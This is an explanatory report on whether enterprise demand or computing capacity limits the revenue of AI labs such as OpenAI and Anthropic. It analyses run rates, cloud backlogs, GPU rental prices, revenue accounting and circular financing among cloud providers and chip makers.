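# Does business demand or computing capacity limit AI revenue? Enterprise adoption and the profitability of AI firms

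## What it means for demand or compute to limit AI revenue

AI labs are companies that develop leading AI models and earn money by letting people and businesses use them. The two largest startups among them are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both run their models on compute, meaning chips and the data centers that hold them, and rent nearly all of it from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue (revenue over a recent short period scaled up to a year, also called a run rate) at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

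People disagree about what keeps these figures from rising even faster. Some think too few businesses are willing to pay for AI, or to pay much. Others think the labs have enough willing buyers but lack the compute to serve them. The answer matters a lot to those who finance data centers, because a new data center will fill with paying work soon after it opens if compute is the limit, but will sit partly unused while still running up bills if demand is.

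### How labs sell AI and what the compute does

Labs sell in four main ways. Software developers and businesses pay by usage, at a price per million tokens, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Companies also buy seats, which are fixed-price subscriptions for one employee each. Consumers pay a monthly subscription or use a free version. Cloud companies resell the models to their own customers. According to Sacra, developers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own programming interface or through cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. Business buyers brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue as of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026).

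Demand for tokens can rise sharply without adding to a lab's revenue, depending on how the lab bills. When a customer billed by usage doubles its use, its bill roughly doubles, but a subscriber who doubles their use pays no more, and the lab has to pay for the extra compute.

AI labs also divide their compute between training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs it to answer users. A lab that runs short of capacity for customers can take some from research and training, but its next model will be weaker. When a lab says it has no compute left to sell, the shortage is therefore partly its own choice. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on inference. On those figures, moving a tenth of the research and training budget to inference would have raised serving capacity by about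 15%, assuming the same chips suit both.

### A simple model

A binding constraint is the limit which, if loosened a little, would raise revenue, while loosening the others would not. Two lines are enough to express the idea:

sales = the smaller of (what customers want at the current price) and (what capacity can serve)

revenue = price × sales

Suppose a lab has inference capacity for 100 trillion tokens a month. The table gives three situations it might face, with invented numbers.

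| Situation | Price per million tokens | Tokens wanted (trillions) | Tokens sold (trillions) | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute binds | $5 | 120 | 100 | $500 million |
| Demand binds | $5 | 80 | 80 | $400 million |
| Price rise clears the queue | $6 | 100 | 100 | $600 million |

At $5 per million tokens, customers want 120 trillion tokens, more than the firm can supply, so compute limits revenue. Capacity for another trillion tokens would bring in $5 million more, while another customer would add nothing, because that customer would have to wait. If a rival releases a better model and demand falls to 80 trillion tokens, a fifth of the capacity sits idle. The firm would then need more buyers to raise revenue, since more chips would only add cost.

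Compute still limits output after the price rises to $6, even though nobody waits, the lab needs no usage caps, and the market looks balanced to an outsider. If demand falls evenly as the price rises, a lab with capacity for 101 trillion tokens could charge $5.95, sell all of them and take in about $601 million. That gain is much smaller than the $5 million from the first situation, since the lower price applies to every token sold. Its size depends on how strongly buyers react to price, which economists call the price elasticity of demand.

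Stronger demand would now raise revenue too. If customers wanted one trillion more tokens at every price, the lab could charge $6.05 and take in $605 million without adding any chips. So the test in which only one limit matters works only at a given price. When prices can move freely, revenue depends on both limits, because compute restricts how many tokens the lab can sell and demand affects how much it can charge for them.

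The scarcest input limits computing capacity. A calculator on the website of a Stanford course sets the growth of supply equal to that of its slowest-growing input: chips, memory, energy or network connections. A lab with plenty of chips can still be short of compute if it lacks the power to run them. Better software adds capacity that a count of chips would miss. Capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026.

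### One lab and the whole market

The model applies to a single lab or to the whole industry, and the limit can differ between the two at the same time. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, while Google's newest model was gaining users. That same month, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. When a business switches labs, its demand moves to the second lab, which needs compute to serve it.

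The two leading labs are also only part of the market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic had the equivalent of somewhat over 1 million. Epoch AI puts the world total at around 20 million. Most AI compute therefore does something other than train and run these two companies' models.

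A lab can also run out of compute while chips stand unused elsewhere, because capacity doesn't move freely between firms. Labs rent large clusters on contracts of four or five years, and they have been renewing their older ones, which keeps those chips off the shorter-term market, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the most common kind of AI chip.)

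### This quarter and the years after it

Computing capacity is close to fixed within a quarter. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that buyers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. A lab can still rent some extra compute at short notice. Anthropic used about $5 billion of it in the third quarter of 2026, which helped turn an operating profit into a loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

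Over several years, computing capacity depends on how much companies decide to build. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and arranging its electricity can take longer than constructing the building. New generation and transmission can take four years or longer, according to the consulting firm Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025). Labs must therefore order capacity now for customers they hope to have around 2030. They do this through compute commitments, which are contracts that oblige them to pay for capacity in future years.

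Rijo reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments in its November 2026 filing and $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter. At that quarter's pace, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Its customers have made no commitments of comparable length, and many can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So a lab could turn buyers away in 2026 for lack of chips and have too many chips in 2029. People who disagree about whether compute is the limit or demand is the danger may both be right, because they may be talking about different years.

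### The signs of each constraint, and how they mislead

Nobody outside a lab can see how many tokens customers would buy if capacity were unlimited, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. Usage caps, waiting lists and rising chip rental prices suggest that compute limits revenue, while idle capacity, price cuts and missed sales targets suggest that demand does. Each sign has at least one other possible explanation.

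**Usage caps.** A usage cap on a fixed-price plan may mean only that heavy users cost more to serve than they pay. On April 20, 2026, GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to the Pro plan of its coding assistant, Copilot, and one of its vice presidents gave cost as the reason, according to the newsletter writer mvidmar. That is a pricing problem, which could arise even if chips were plentiful.

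**Waiting lists.** A queue exists only at the current price, and a higher price might clear it, as in the example above. The same buyer can also join several queues. If a company asks three cloud providers for the same thousand chips, their waiting lists will show requests for three thousand.

**Chip rents** have the advantage of being prices that people pay. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's survey of more than 100 market participants, and short-term capacity sold out across all chip types. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips reached $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days.

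SemiAnalysis itself gives reasons for care, though. Holders of scarce capacity refused to give it up, which makes a shortage look worse than underlying use would. Dearer memory chips pushed up the price of servers, and some operators delayed or dropped projects as a result, so part of the squeeze came from costs. Providers of short-term rentals also tend to leave their posted price alone for long periods and let the share of chips in use go up and down, which makes that share the better signal. (SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals in it, so it isn't a disinterested observer.)

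The direction of the price trend can depend on the chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median posted on-demand price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some of the rise comes from a change in what providers list, since the newest group includes Nvidia's B300, which nobody could rent in October 2024.

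Chips may sit idle because there is no demand for them, because they lack power or networking equipment, or because they are reserved for the busiest hours of the day. A lab with enough chips to answer quickly at 10 a.m. in New York will have spare capacity at 3 a.m.

**Price cuts.** A lab may cut prices because it is short of customers or because its costs have fallen. The cost of producing a token of a given quality has been falling steadily, and a price cut that follows lower costs may bring in enough new use to fill the lab's capacity again.

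A lab can miss a sales target because demand is weak, but also because the target was too high, a rival has a better model, or the lab lacked the compute to serve the buyers it had found.

The signs can also reverse quickly. In mid-2024 the investor David Cahn wrote in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* that the chip shortage of late 2023 had almost entirely ended and that most people he spoke to could get GPUs fairly easily. Less than two years later, SemiAnalysis compared finding them to buying tickets for the last flight out. The most persuasive evidence is a combination of signs that is hard to explain any other way, such as full utilization along with rising prices paid by customers who use what they rent.

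### Annualized revenue, booked revenue and backlog

This debate uses three measures of sales, which can differ by a factor of two for the same company on the same date. One is booked revenue, which a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. For example, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's booked revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17 billion, a figure taken from the company's stock-market filing.

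Annualized revenue is a projection. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies its monthly subscription revenue by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Other companies project from a quarter or even a single day, Forlini notes. In an example from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, $65 billion annualized is about $5.4 billion a month. For a fast-growing company, the annualized figure is much higher than the revenue earned over the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with $9 billion of annualized revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that it earned $4.5 billion that year. One unusually good or bad month can also distort the measure, in large part because of usage billing.

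Backlog, which filings call remaining performance obligations, is revenue from signed contracts for services the company has not yet delivered. In Anthropic's filing, it consists of advance payments and revenue not yet recognized from contracts that customers cannot cancel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). How fast it becomes revenue depends largely on how much customers use. A growing backlog can mean that customers have ordered more than a company can yet serve, or that they have signed longer contracts. A small backlog is weak evidence of low demand if a lab's customers mostly pay as they go.

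### Why the labs' revenue figures don't compare directly

Reported revenue also depends on how a firm accounts for sales through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider that keeps $30, the midpoint of the 20% to 40% range that Epoch AI infers. Anthropic uses gross reporting, so it books $100 of revenue and lists the $30 as a sales and marketing expense. Under net reporting, it would book $70. Its profit is the same under both methods, but its revenue and profit margin differ.

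When customers bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI treated Microsoft as the seller and booked only its own share as revenue. Semafor reported in April 2026 that this share was 20 cents of each dollar. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute behind those sales, as Epoch AI notes, whereas Anthropic does pay for the compute behind its cloud sales. After a renegotiation that month, OpenAI no longer receives any share of what Microsoft earns from hosting OpenAI's models. Businesses that use the models through Microsoft's cloud still add to demand for them, but they now add nothing to OpenAI's revenue.

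How the accounting rules apply depends on which company is the principal, which controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivery, and which is the agent. Two firms with the same business model can reach different conclusions, the accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). But OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, argued that Anthropic's method inflated its run rate, in an internal memo described in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

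Gross reporting enlarges Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but not by enough to change the ranking. Net reporting would cut Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%, a person familiar with its finances told Axios. With Anthropic at about $65 billion annualized and OpenAI at about $40 billion in September 2026, that would shrink the lead from $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion. Counting OpenAI's revenue gross instead gives a correction of similar size. Semafor's source said it would have added up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate in April. The gross figure is more useful for judging demand, since it is closer to what customers spend, while the net figure is more useful for judging what a lab has left to pay for compute.

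### Who holds which view

The argument that compute limits AI revenue comes mostly from people who study compute or trade in it. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return several times their cost, so chip rents could rise a long way before they deterred buyers. Tunguz, a venture investor, cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029. Google has said that it lacked the capacity to serve all its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold.

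Epoch AI's estimate is the most explicit of these, though Epoch stresses how uncertain it is. It estimated that Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, all running one open model, could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much text the model must read for each request. For short and medium-length requests, that was enough to cover all the tokens then processed worldwide. But at those growth rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would be gone in about eighteen months. The demand figure, however, counts tokens processed, whether sold or given away. In the model above, this is the smaller of demand and capacity, so it cannot keep growing faster than capacity once the surplus is used up.

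On the other side, the bank UBS argued in 2025 that chip supply was easing and that attention would turn to whether demand could justify the spending. It said business demand was lagging and was the main source of risk, because organizations were moving slowly and saw unclear returns. Yet UBS expected total demand to be sufficient, with training and consumer use sustaining the market until businesses caught up. The rise in rents a few months later made its view of supply outdated, but its doubts about business demand don't depend on that view.

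An intermediate view is that buyers are willing but slow to put AI to work. In a customer survey by the analyst firm TBR for the second half of 2025, 55% of respondents were raising their technology budgets to support AI, up from 48% a year earlier. TBR's *Closing the Gap* concludes that demand is not the main constraint, but leaves open how quickly sellers can turn buyers' interest into regular use. Under the model, slow adoption is still a demand limit, because a company that intends to buy next year does not increase demand for tokens this month.

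### How much revenue the investment needs

The argument began in September 2023, when Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked where the revenue to pay for all the chips would come from. He took Nvidia's forecast revenue at a yearly rate and doubled it, because chips make up about half the cost of a data center. He then doubled it again, because companies selling services on those chips need a 50% gross margin. This put the revenue needed at $200 billion. By June 2024 the figure was $600 billion, which implies chip sales of about $150 billion a year. Cahn then credited the big technology companies with generous amounts of new AI revenue ($10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six others) and still found a shortfall of about $500 billion. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI at the time, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

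Bain reached a larger number in September 2025 using a different method. It estimated that meeting the expected demand for compute by 2030 would take $500 billion of investment a year. It concluded that this would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, based on the ratio of investment to revenue that cloud companies can sustain. Even if companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them, the total would fall $800 billion short.

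Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's worth of data centers must earn over their whole life, while Bain's is the revenue needed every year. For the roughly $750 billion that large cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, Cahn's method gives $1.5 trillion in total and Bain's ratio gives $3 trillion a year. Cahn's *AI’s $1.5T Question*, published in July 2026, gives the same $1.5 trillion and puts the running total since ChatGPT's launch at about $3 trillion.

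Actual revenue has grown faster than the revenue required, though from a tiny base. Cahn's estimate of the yearly requirement rose two and a half times between June 2024 and July 2026. Over about the same period, OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold, and Anthropic's went from almost nothing to a rumored $60 billion annualized. Together, the two labs' annualized revenue was then about $100 billion. The data centers of 2026 alone would have to earn $300 billion a year if their revenue were spread evenly over five years.

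*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) used a stricter count and found less business AI revenue. Filings and executives' disclosures could support $63 billion to $73 billion as of May 2026, once sales that two companies had both counted were removed. Published estimates ranged from $37 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion, mostly because they defined the market differently. Some of the money also returns to its source when a chip maker or cloud company invests in a lab that spends the funds on the investor's products. The research firm IDC (2026) considers it nearly impossible to separate such flows from independent demand using reported figures.

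We can't tell from a gap of this kind whether demand or compute limits revenue today. Companies pay for a data center years before it earns its full revenue, so a lab with every chip sold out would show the same shortfall as a lab with no customers. Cahn and Bain calculated how much buyers will have to spend once the new capacity is running. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) predicted that many data centers would fall behind schedule that year even as more people took up AI.

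## Google Cloud and its rivals had more orders than capacity

The best evidence that compute limits AI revenue comes from the companies that rent it out. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI and office software to businesses, reported $20 billion of revenue for the first quarter of 2026, up 63% from a year earlier. On April 29, 2026, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, how he allocated scarce computing capacity among projects. Pichai answered that Google was short of compute in the near term and that its cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

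This is almost exactly what it means for compute to be the binding constraint, although the shortage was partly Google's own choice, as it was at the AI labs. In the same answer, Pichai explained that Google first plans for the compute its AI research division needs to train new models, because everything else depends on them, and then for Search, YouTube and Cloud. The shortage was still real, since giving cloud customers more chips would have meant taking them from another use that Google valued.

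### Google's orders, revenue and spending

Alphabet's quarterly reports show how quickly Google Cloud grew while it was short of capacity.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue | Growth on the year | Backlog at end of quarter | Backlog in quarters of revenue | Alphabet's capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2025 | $13.6 billion | 32% | $106 billion | 8 | $22.4 billion |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | $15.2 billion | 34% | $155 billion | 10 | $24.0 billion |
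| Oct–Dec 2025 | $17.7 billion | 48% | $240 billion | 14 | $27.9 billion |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $20.0 billion | 63% | $462 billion | 23 | $35.7 billion |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $24.8 billion | 82% | $514 billion | 21 | $44.9 billion |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $30.7 billion | 103% | $568 billion | 18 | $51.4 billion |

The last backlog figure, from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), covers all of Alphabet, not just Cloud.

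Longer contracts also raise the backlog, so the timing of delivery is more informative than the total. In April 2026, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expected just over half of the $462 billion backlog to become revenue within 24 months. That averages about $29 billion a quarter, compared with Google Cloud's total revenue of $20 billion a quarter at the time. Google had therefore sold more for the next two years than it could deliver without expanding.

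Part of the backlog was for AI chips that customers install in their own buildings, rather than for computing in Google's data centers. Ashkenazi attributed the first-quarter jump partly to sales of these chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google designs. Google used to offer TPUs only through its cloud, but it now also sells them to selected customers.

Google sells its chips despite being short of compute. Pichai said it does so because some customers, such as trading firms, want the hardware on their own premises, and because larger volumes lower Google's costs. The sales would also make sense if Google were shorter of buildings and electricity than of chips, because the buyer provides both.

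Cloud's profit margin is better evidence than its backlog that Google hadn't built ahead of demand. If it had, idle machines would have added depreciation and running costs without adding revenue, and the margin would have shrunk. Cloud's operating margin rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32.9% a year later. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports a margin of 36.2% for the third quarter of 2026. Ashkenazi credited revenue growth and efficiency for the rise up to April. The analyst who asked her about it suggested that pricing might also have helped, but she didn't mention prices in her answer.

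Some of the growth had little to do with renting out compute. Google completed its purchase of the security company Wiz in March 2026, which added Wiz's sales to Cloud's revenue. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to growth in the third quarter. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described growth without those sales as very strong.

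Alphabet has backed its claim of a capacity shortage with a great deal of money. It expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $300 billion in 2027. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to minus $9.1 billion in the third. Its long-term debt rose from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year, according to *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss* (Wheatley, 2026). Alphabet also raised $84.8 billion by selling shares. Executives have an obvious reason to blame a shortage for sales they didn't make, but few companies would spend and raise this much to support an excuse. Alphabet's forecast could still be wrong, even if it is sincere.

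Alphabet has now committed to spend far more than its customers have contracted to pay it. Rijo counts $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started, nearly twice the backlog. The comparison is rough because the commitments also cover video rights and equipment for Google's own products. Even so, Google will need many customers who have not yet signed contracts.

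### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was also short of capacity, and the company repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when the shortage would end. In January 2025, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected supply to roughly match demand by the end of June. By July, she expected the shortage to last until December. In October, Microsoft's executives moved the date again, to sometime after June 2026, according to *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* (Foley, 2025).

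Hood said that month that Microsoft had expected to catch up but demand had kept rising (Microsoft, 2025). Late construction could also explain why the expected catch-up date kept moving, but Microsoft was adding capacity quickly. It planned to increase its AI data center capacity by more than 80% that year, according to *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

Azure's revenue grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025. On a call in January 2026, Hood said that growth would have been over 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft had kept some of them for research and for its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. Hood's figure is only a lower limit, but it doesn't show that the shortage reduced Azure's growth by a large amount.

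Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had reported a capacity shortage earlier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in February 2025 that AWS could have grown faster than its 19% with more chips and power. In October he said that Amazon was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could add it. In the last quarter of 2025, AWS's growth reached 24% and its backlog rose from $200 billion to $244 billion. Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. The faster growth is consistent with capacity having limited sales, although AWS grew much more slowly than Google Cloud.

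Oracle was the most extreme case. In June 2025, Safra Catz, then its chief executive, said that it was turning customers away or scheduling them for later. Its backlog rose from $138 billion at the end of May to $455 billion at the end of August and $523 billion at the end of November. One customer accounted for most of the increase between May and August. In December, Oracle raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year to about $50 billion.

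### Whether the shortage eased

Supply grew enormously between early 2025 and late 2026, but the shortage didn't end. In July 2026, when Google Cloud's growth had reached 82%, Google's chief executive told investors that the company was still short of supply (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Use of Google's models through its API rose from 10 billion tokens a minute at the end of 2025 to 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 22 billion in the second.

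Google's autumn results showed one sign that it was catching up. Between March and September 2026, Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by more than half while its backlog rose by less than a quarter, so the backlog fell from 23 times quarterly revenue to 18 times. The backlog still grew in dollars, however, because customers were signing new contracts faster than Google was delivering on old ones.

Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was below the $55.1 billion that analysts expected, but Wheatley reports that the company kept its full-year forecast. To meet it, Alphabet would have to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Late equipment deliveries could have pushed spending into that quarter, but so could the ordinary timing of payments.

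The scarcest input seems to have changed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that his problem was a lack of powered buildings close to where he needed them, and that he could end up with chips he couldn't plug in. A year later, components were short as well. Intel said that shortages of memory, packaging (the step that assembles finished chips) and other parts were holding back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

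### What a rising rent for an old chip implies

Chip rental prices provide evidence independent of executives' statements, and they support the cloud companies' account only from late 2025 onward. In June 2025, while Amazon was describing a shortage, AWS cut its prices for some Nvidia chips by up to 45%. By October, one-year rents for the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, had fallen to $1.70 an hour. A company that urgently needed computing power could have rented those chips, which were already installed and connected to electricity. The shortage of early 2025 was therefore probably limited to large clusters, the newest chips and particular companies.

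Prices then began to rise. In January 2026, as the rental price of an H100 was climbing to $2.35 an hour, AWS raised the price of some reserved blocks of Nvidia chips by about 15%.

A rise like this is unusual, because an old chip normally loses value as better ones arrive. Suppose a new chip does twice the work of an old one and rents for $4 an hour. A buyer who can get the new chip should pay no more than $2 an hour for the old one. If old chips rent for $2.35, either buyers can't get enough new chips or the new chips are less useful to them than their specifications suggest.

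Actual rental prices allow a rough version of this test. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour in April 2026, about 1.7 times the H100's price in March. But the B200, one of the Blackwell chips, can move data from its memory about 2.4 times as fast as the H100, which matters a great deal for inference. So for work limited by memory speed, H100 renters were paying more per unit of computing than Blackwell renters. That makes sense if they couldn't get Blackwells or couldn't move their software quickly. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the two prices come from different surveys and may cover different contract lengths.

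Cloud companies typically spread the cost of a server over five or six years, but critics have argued that AI chips become obsolete sooner. The rise in H100 rents in the chip's fourth year is strong evidence against that view, at least while the shortage lasts. But posted rents for the oldest group of chips in Sarı's index still fell, because buyers wanted more compute but not from chips that were too inefficient.

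### How much of the backlog comes from AI labs

A cloud company's backlog counts orders from a bank that uses AI to answer letters the same way as orders from an AI lab that hopes to sell its models to the bank. The lab's orders are only indirect evidence of business demand, because they depend on the lab's forecast of its own sales.

OpenAI alone accounts for a very large share of these orders. In October 2025 it agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Three months later, Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion, up 110% from a year earlier, with about 45% of it from OpenAI. The backlog had grown by $233 billion in a quarter, less than OpenAI's order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had signed a contract with Oracle for about $300 billion over roughly five years. Oracle's backlog had just risen by $317 billion.

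| Company | Backlog at the end of 2025 | Of which OpenAI, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $625 billion | $281 billion |
| Oracle (end of November) | $523 billion | $300 billion |
| Amazon | $244 billion | $38 billion |
| Google Cloud | $240 billion | left out |
| Total | $1,632 billion | $619 billion |

The Amazon figure is the value of a seven-year contract that OpenAI signed in November 2025. By this estimate, OpenAI, which was still losing money, had placed almost two-fifths of the four companies' orders. The estimate slightly overstates OpenAI's share because it includes some orders OpenAI had already used, but it also understates that share because it leaves out anything OpenAI bought from Google. Anthropic, which had committed to $30 billion of Azure services, is not included.

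Labs are also among Google's large customers, but their share of its backlog is harder to establish. SiliconANGLE's *Rampant cloud growth propels Alphabet to $100B quarterly revenue milestone* (2025) reports that Google's billion-dollar deals in 2025 included one with Anthropic and one worth $10 billion with Meta. In October 2026, Kurian listed AI labs first among the buyers of TPUs. Given Anthropic's $895 billion of compute commitments, the labs' share of cloud orders may well have risen since the end of 2025.

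These contracts reflect the demand the labs expect rather than purchases businesses have already made. OpenAI's $619 billion of orders equals more than twelve years of its revenue at the November 2026 rate of about $50 billion a year. If the expected revenue doesn't arrive, the cloud companies will have to renegotiate, find other customers or take the loss.

### Circular financing

The labs' orders are weaker evidence still when their suppliers help to pay for them, an arrangement known as circular financing.

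In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, in return for shares. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia chips. Microsoft would record Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue and spend part of them on chips, which Nvidia would record as sales. Up to half of Anthropic's payments could therefore come from money the two suppliers had invested in it.

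The sales are still real. Anthropic gets computing power that it uses, and the investors get shares that they could sell. At least half the money has to come from elsewhere, such as Anthropic's customers or other investors. But the order is no longer an independent measure of demand, because the supplier helped to create that demand. The arrangement also concentrates risk. If Anthropic's customers stopped paying, Microsoft would lose Anthropic as a customer, and its Anthropic shares would fall in value.

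Google has a smaller arrangement with some of the same features. Rijo reports that one contract in Google's backlog, worth $16.8 billion, is with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. Crux offers Google's TPU systems to other customers. Google can treat Crux as an outside buyer because it holds only a minority stake. If it controlled Crux, the contract would be an internal transfer and couldn't count as backlog. The contract is about 3% of Alphabet's backlog, so removing it would hardly change the total.

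Alphabet's guarantees are a larger item, covering up to $98.5 billion of other companies' data center and power equipment costs if the tenants or buyers fail to pay. Such guarantees make it easier for a data center developer to borrow and build for a young AI company with a weak credit record. A chip supplier that gives a guarantee pays only if the tenant or buyer doesn't, so the guarantee can support demand for its chips without appearing in its capital spending.

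Anthropic, at least, currently pays for little of its compute with suppliers' money. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so its customers' payments covered about 97% of its operating costs, including training. The circularity argument is more convincing for future years, when the labs' bills will be many times larger than their present revenue.

### Orders from ordinary firms

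The cloud companies reply that demand comes from far more than a few labs. Pichai said in April 2026 that Google Cloud was winning new customers at twice the previous year's rate and had doubled its number of deals worth between $100 million and $1 billion. Revenue from products built on Google's generative models had grown nearly 800% in a year, though he didn't give the amount. He named the manufacturer Bosch, the drug maker Merck and the food company Mars as users of Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product. By October nearly 90% of the 100 largest American companies used it, according to Haranas. Customers who had used it a year earlier had more than quadrupled their spending.

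Customer counts can mislead, because a company with one small project counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Google also reported that more than 2,600 customers had each used at least 100 billion tokens in the past year, and about 75 had used at least ten trillion. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the lower threshold implies spending of at least $100,000 per customer, or $260 million in total, and the higher threshold implies at least $750 million from the 75 heaviest users. Google Cloud's revenue over the same twelve months was about $93 billion. Actual spending could be far higher than these minimums, but the counts are better evidence of how many firms have begun to use Google's models than of how much they pay.

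Spending beyond what a contract requires is stronger evidence of demand, because customers choose to buy the extra computing, and those that had overestimated their needs would fall short of their commitments. Google's customers exceeded their initial commitments by 45% in the first quarter of 2026 and by more than 50% in the second. AI labs may account for part of this, since Anthropic was buying all the short-term capacity it could find.

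Microsoft's January 2026 figures separate the two kinds of customer most clearly. Excluding OpenAI's share, its backlog was about $344 billion, spread across many products, industries and countries, and had grown 28% in a year. That remainder still included Anthropic's $30 billion and ordinary software subscriptions that need few AI chips. Orders from the rest of Microsoft's customers were therefore growing at a good pace, but no more than about a quarter as fast as the total backlog, which grew 110%.

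## Anthropic's shortage of compute and its slower third quarter

Anthropic rents its computing capacity and sells mostly to businesses, so a limit on either capacity or business demand should affect its sales. In the spring of 2026 it had more customers than it could comfortably serve. In August and September its revenue almost stopped growing, although it was still paying high prices for extra chips. A single constraint is unlikely to explain both the spring shortage and the later slowdown.

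### A spring ahead of plan

Anthropic told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter and a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It booked $11.6 billion, and its run rate reached $65 billion. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 in early April, Patience reports. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) noted in June that the company kept beating its growth targets. A lab that orders most of its chips long in advance runs short of compute when its sales far exceed its target.

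The most quoted figure that spring came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said the business had grown "80-fold". This only makes sense as an annualized rate, which is how much a company would grow in a year if it kept up one quarter's growth rate for four quarters. Anthropic's run rate roughly tripled in the first quarter, and tripling four times gives 81-fold growth. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes the 80-fold growth as happening in the first quarter alone, but that would have raised the run rate from $9 billion in January to $720 billion by the end of March.

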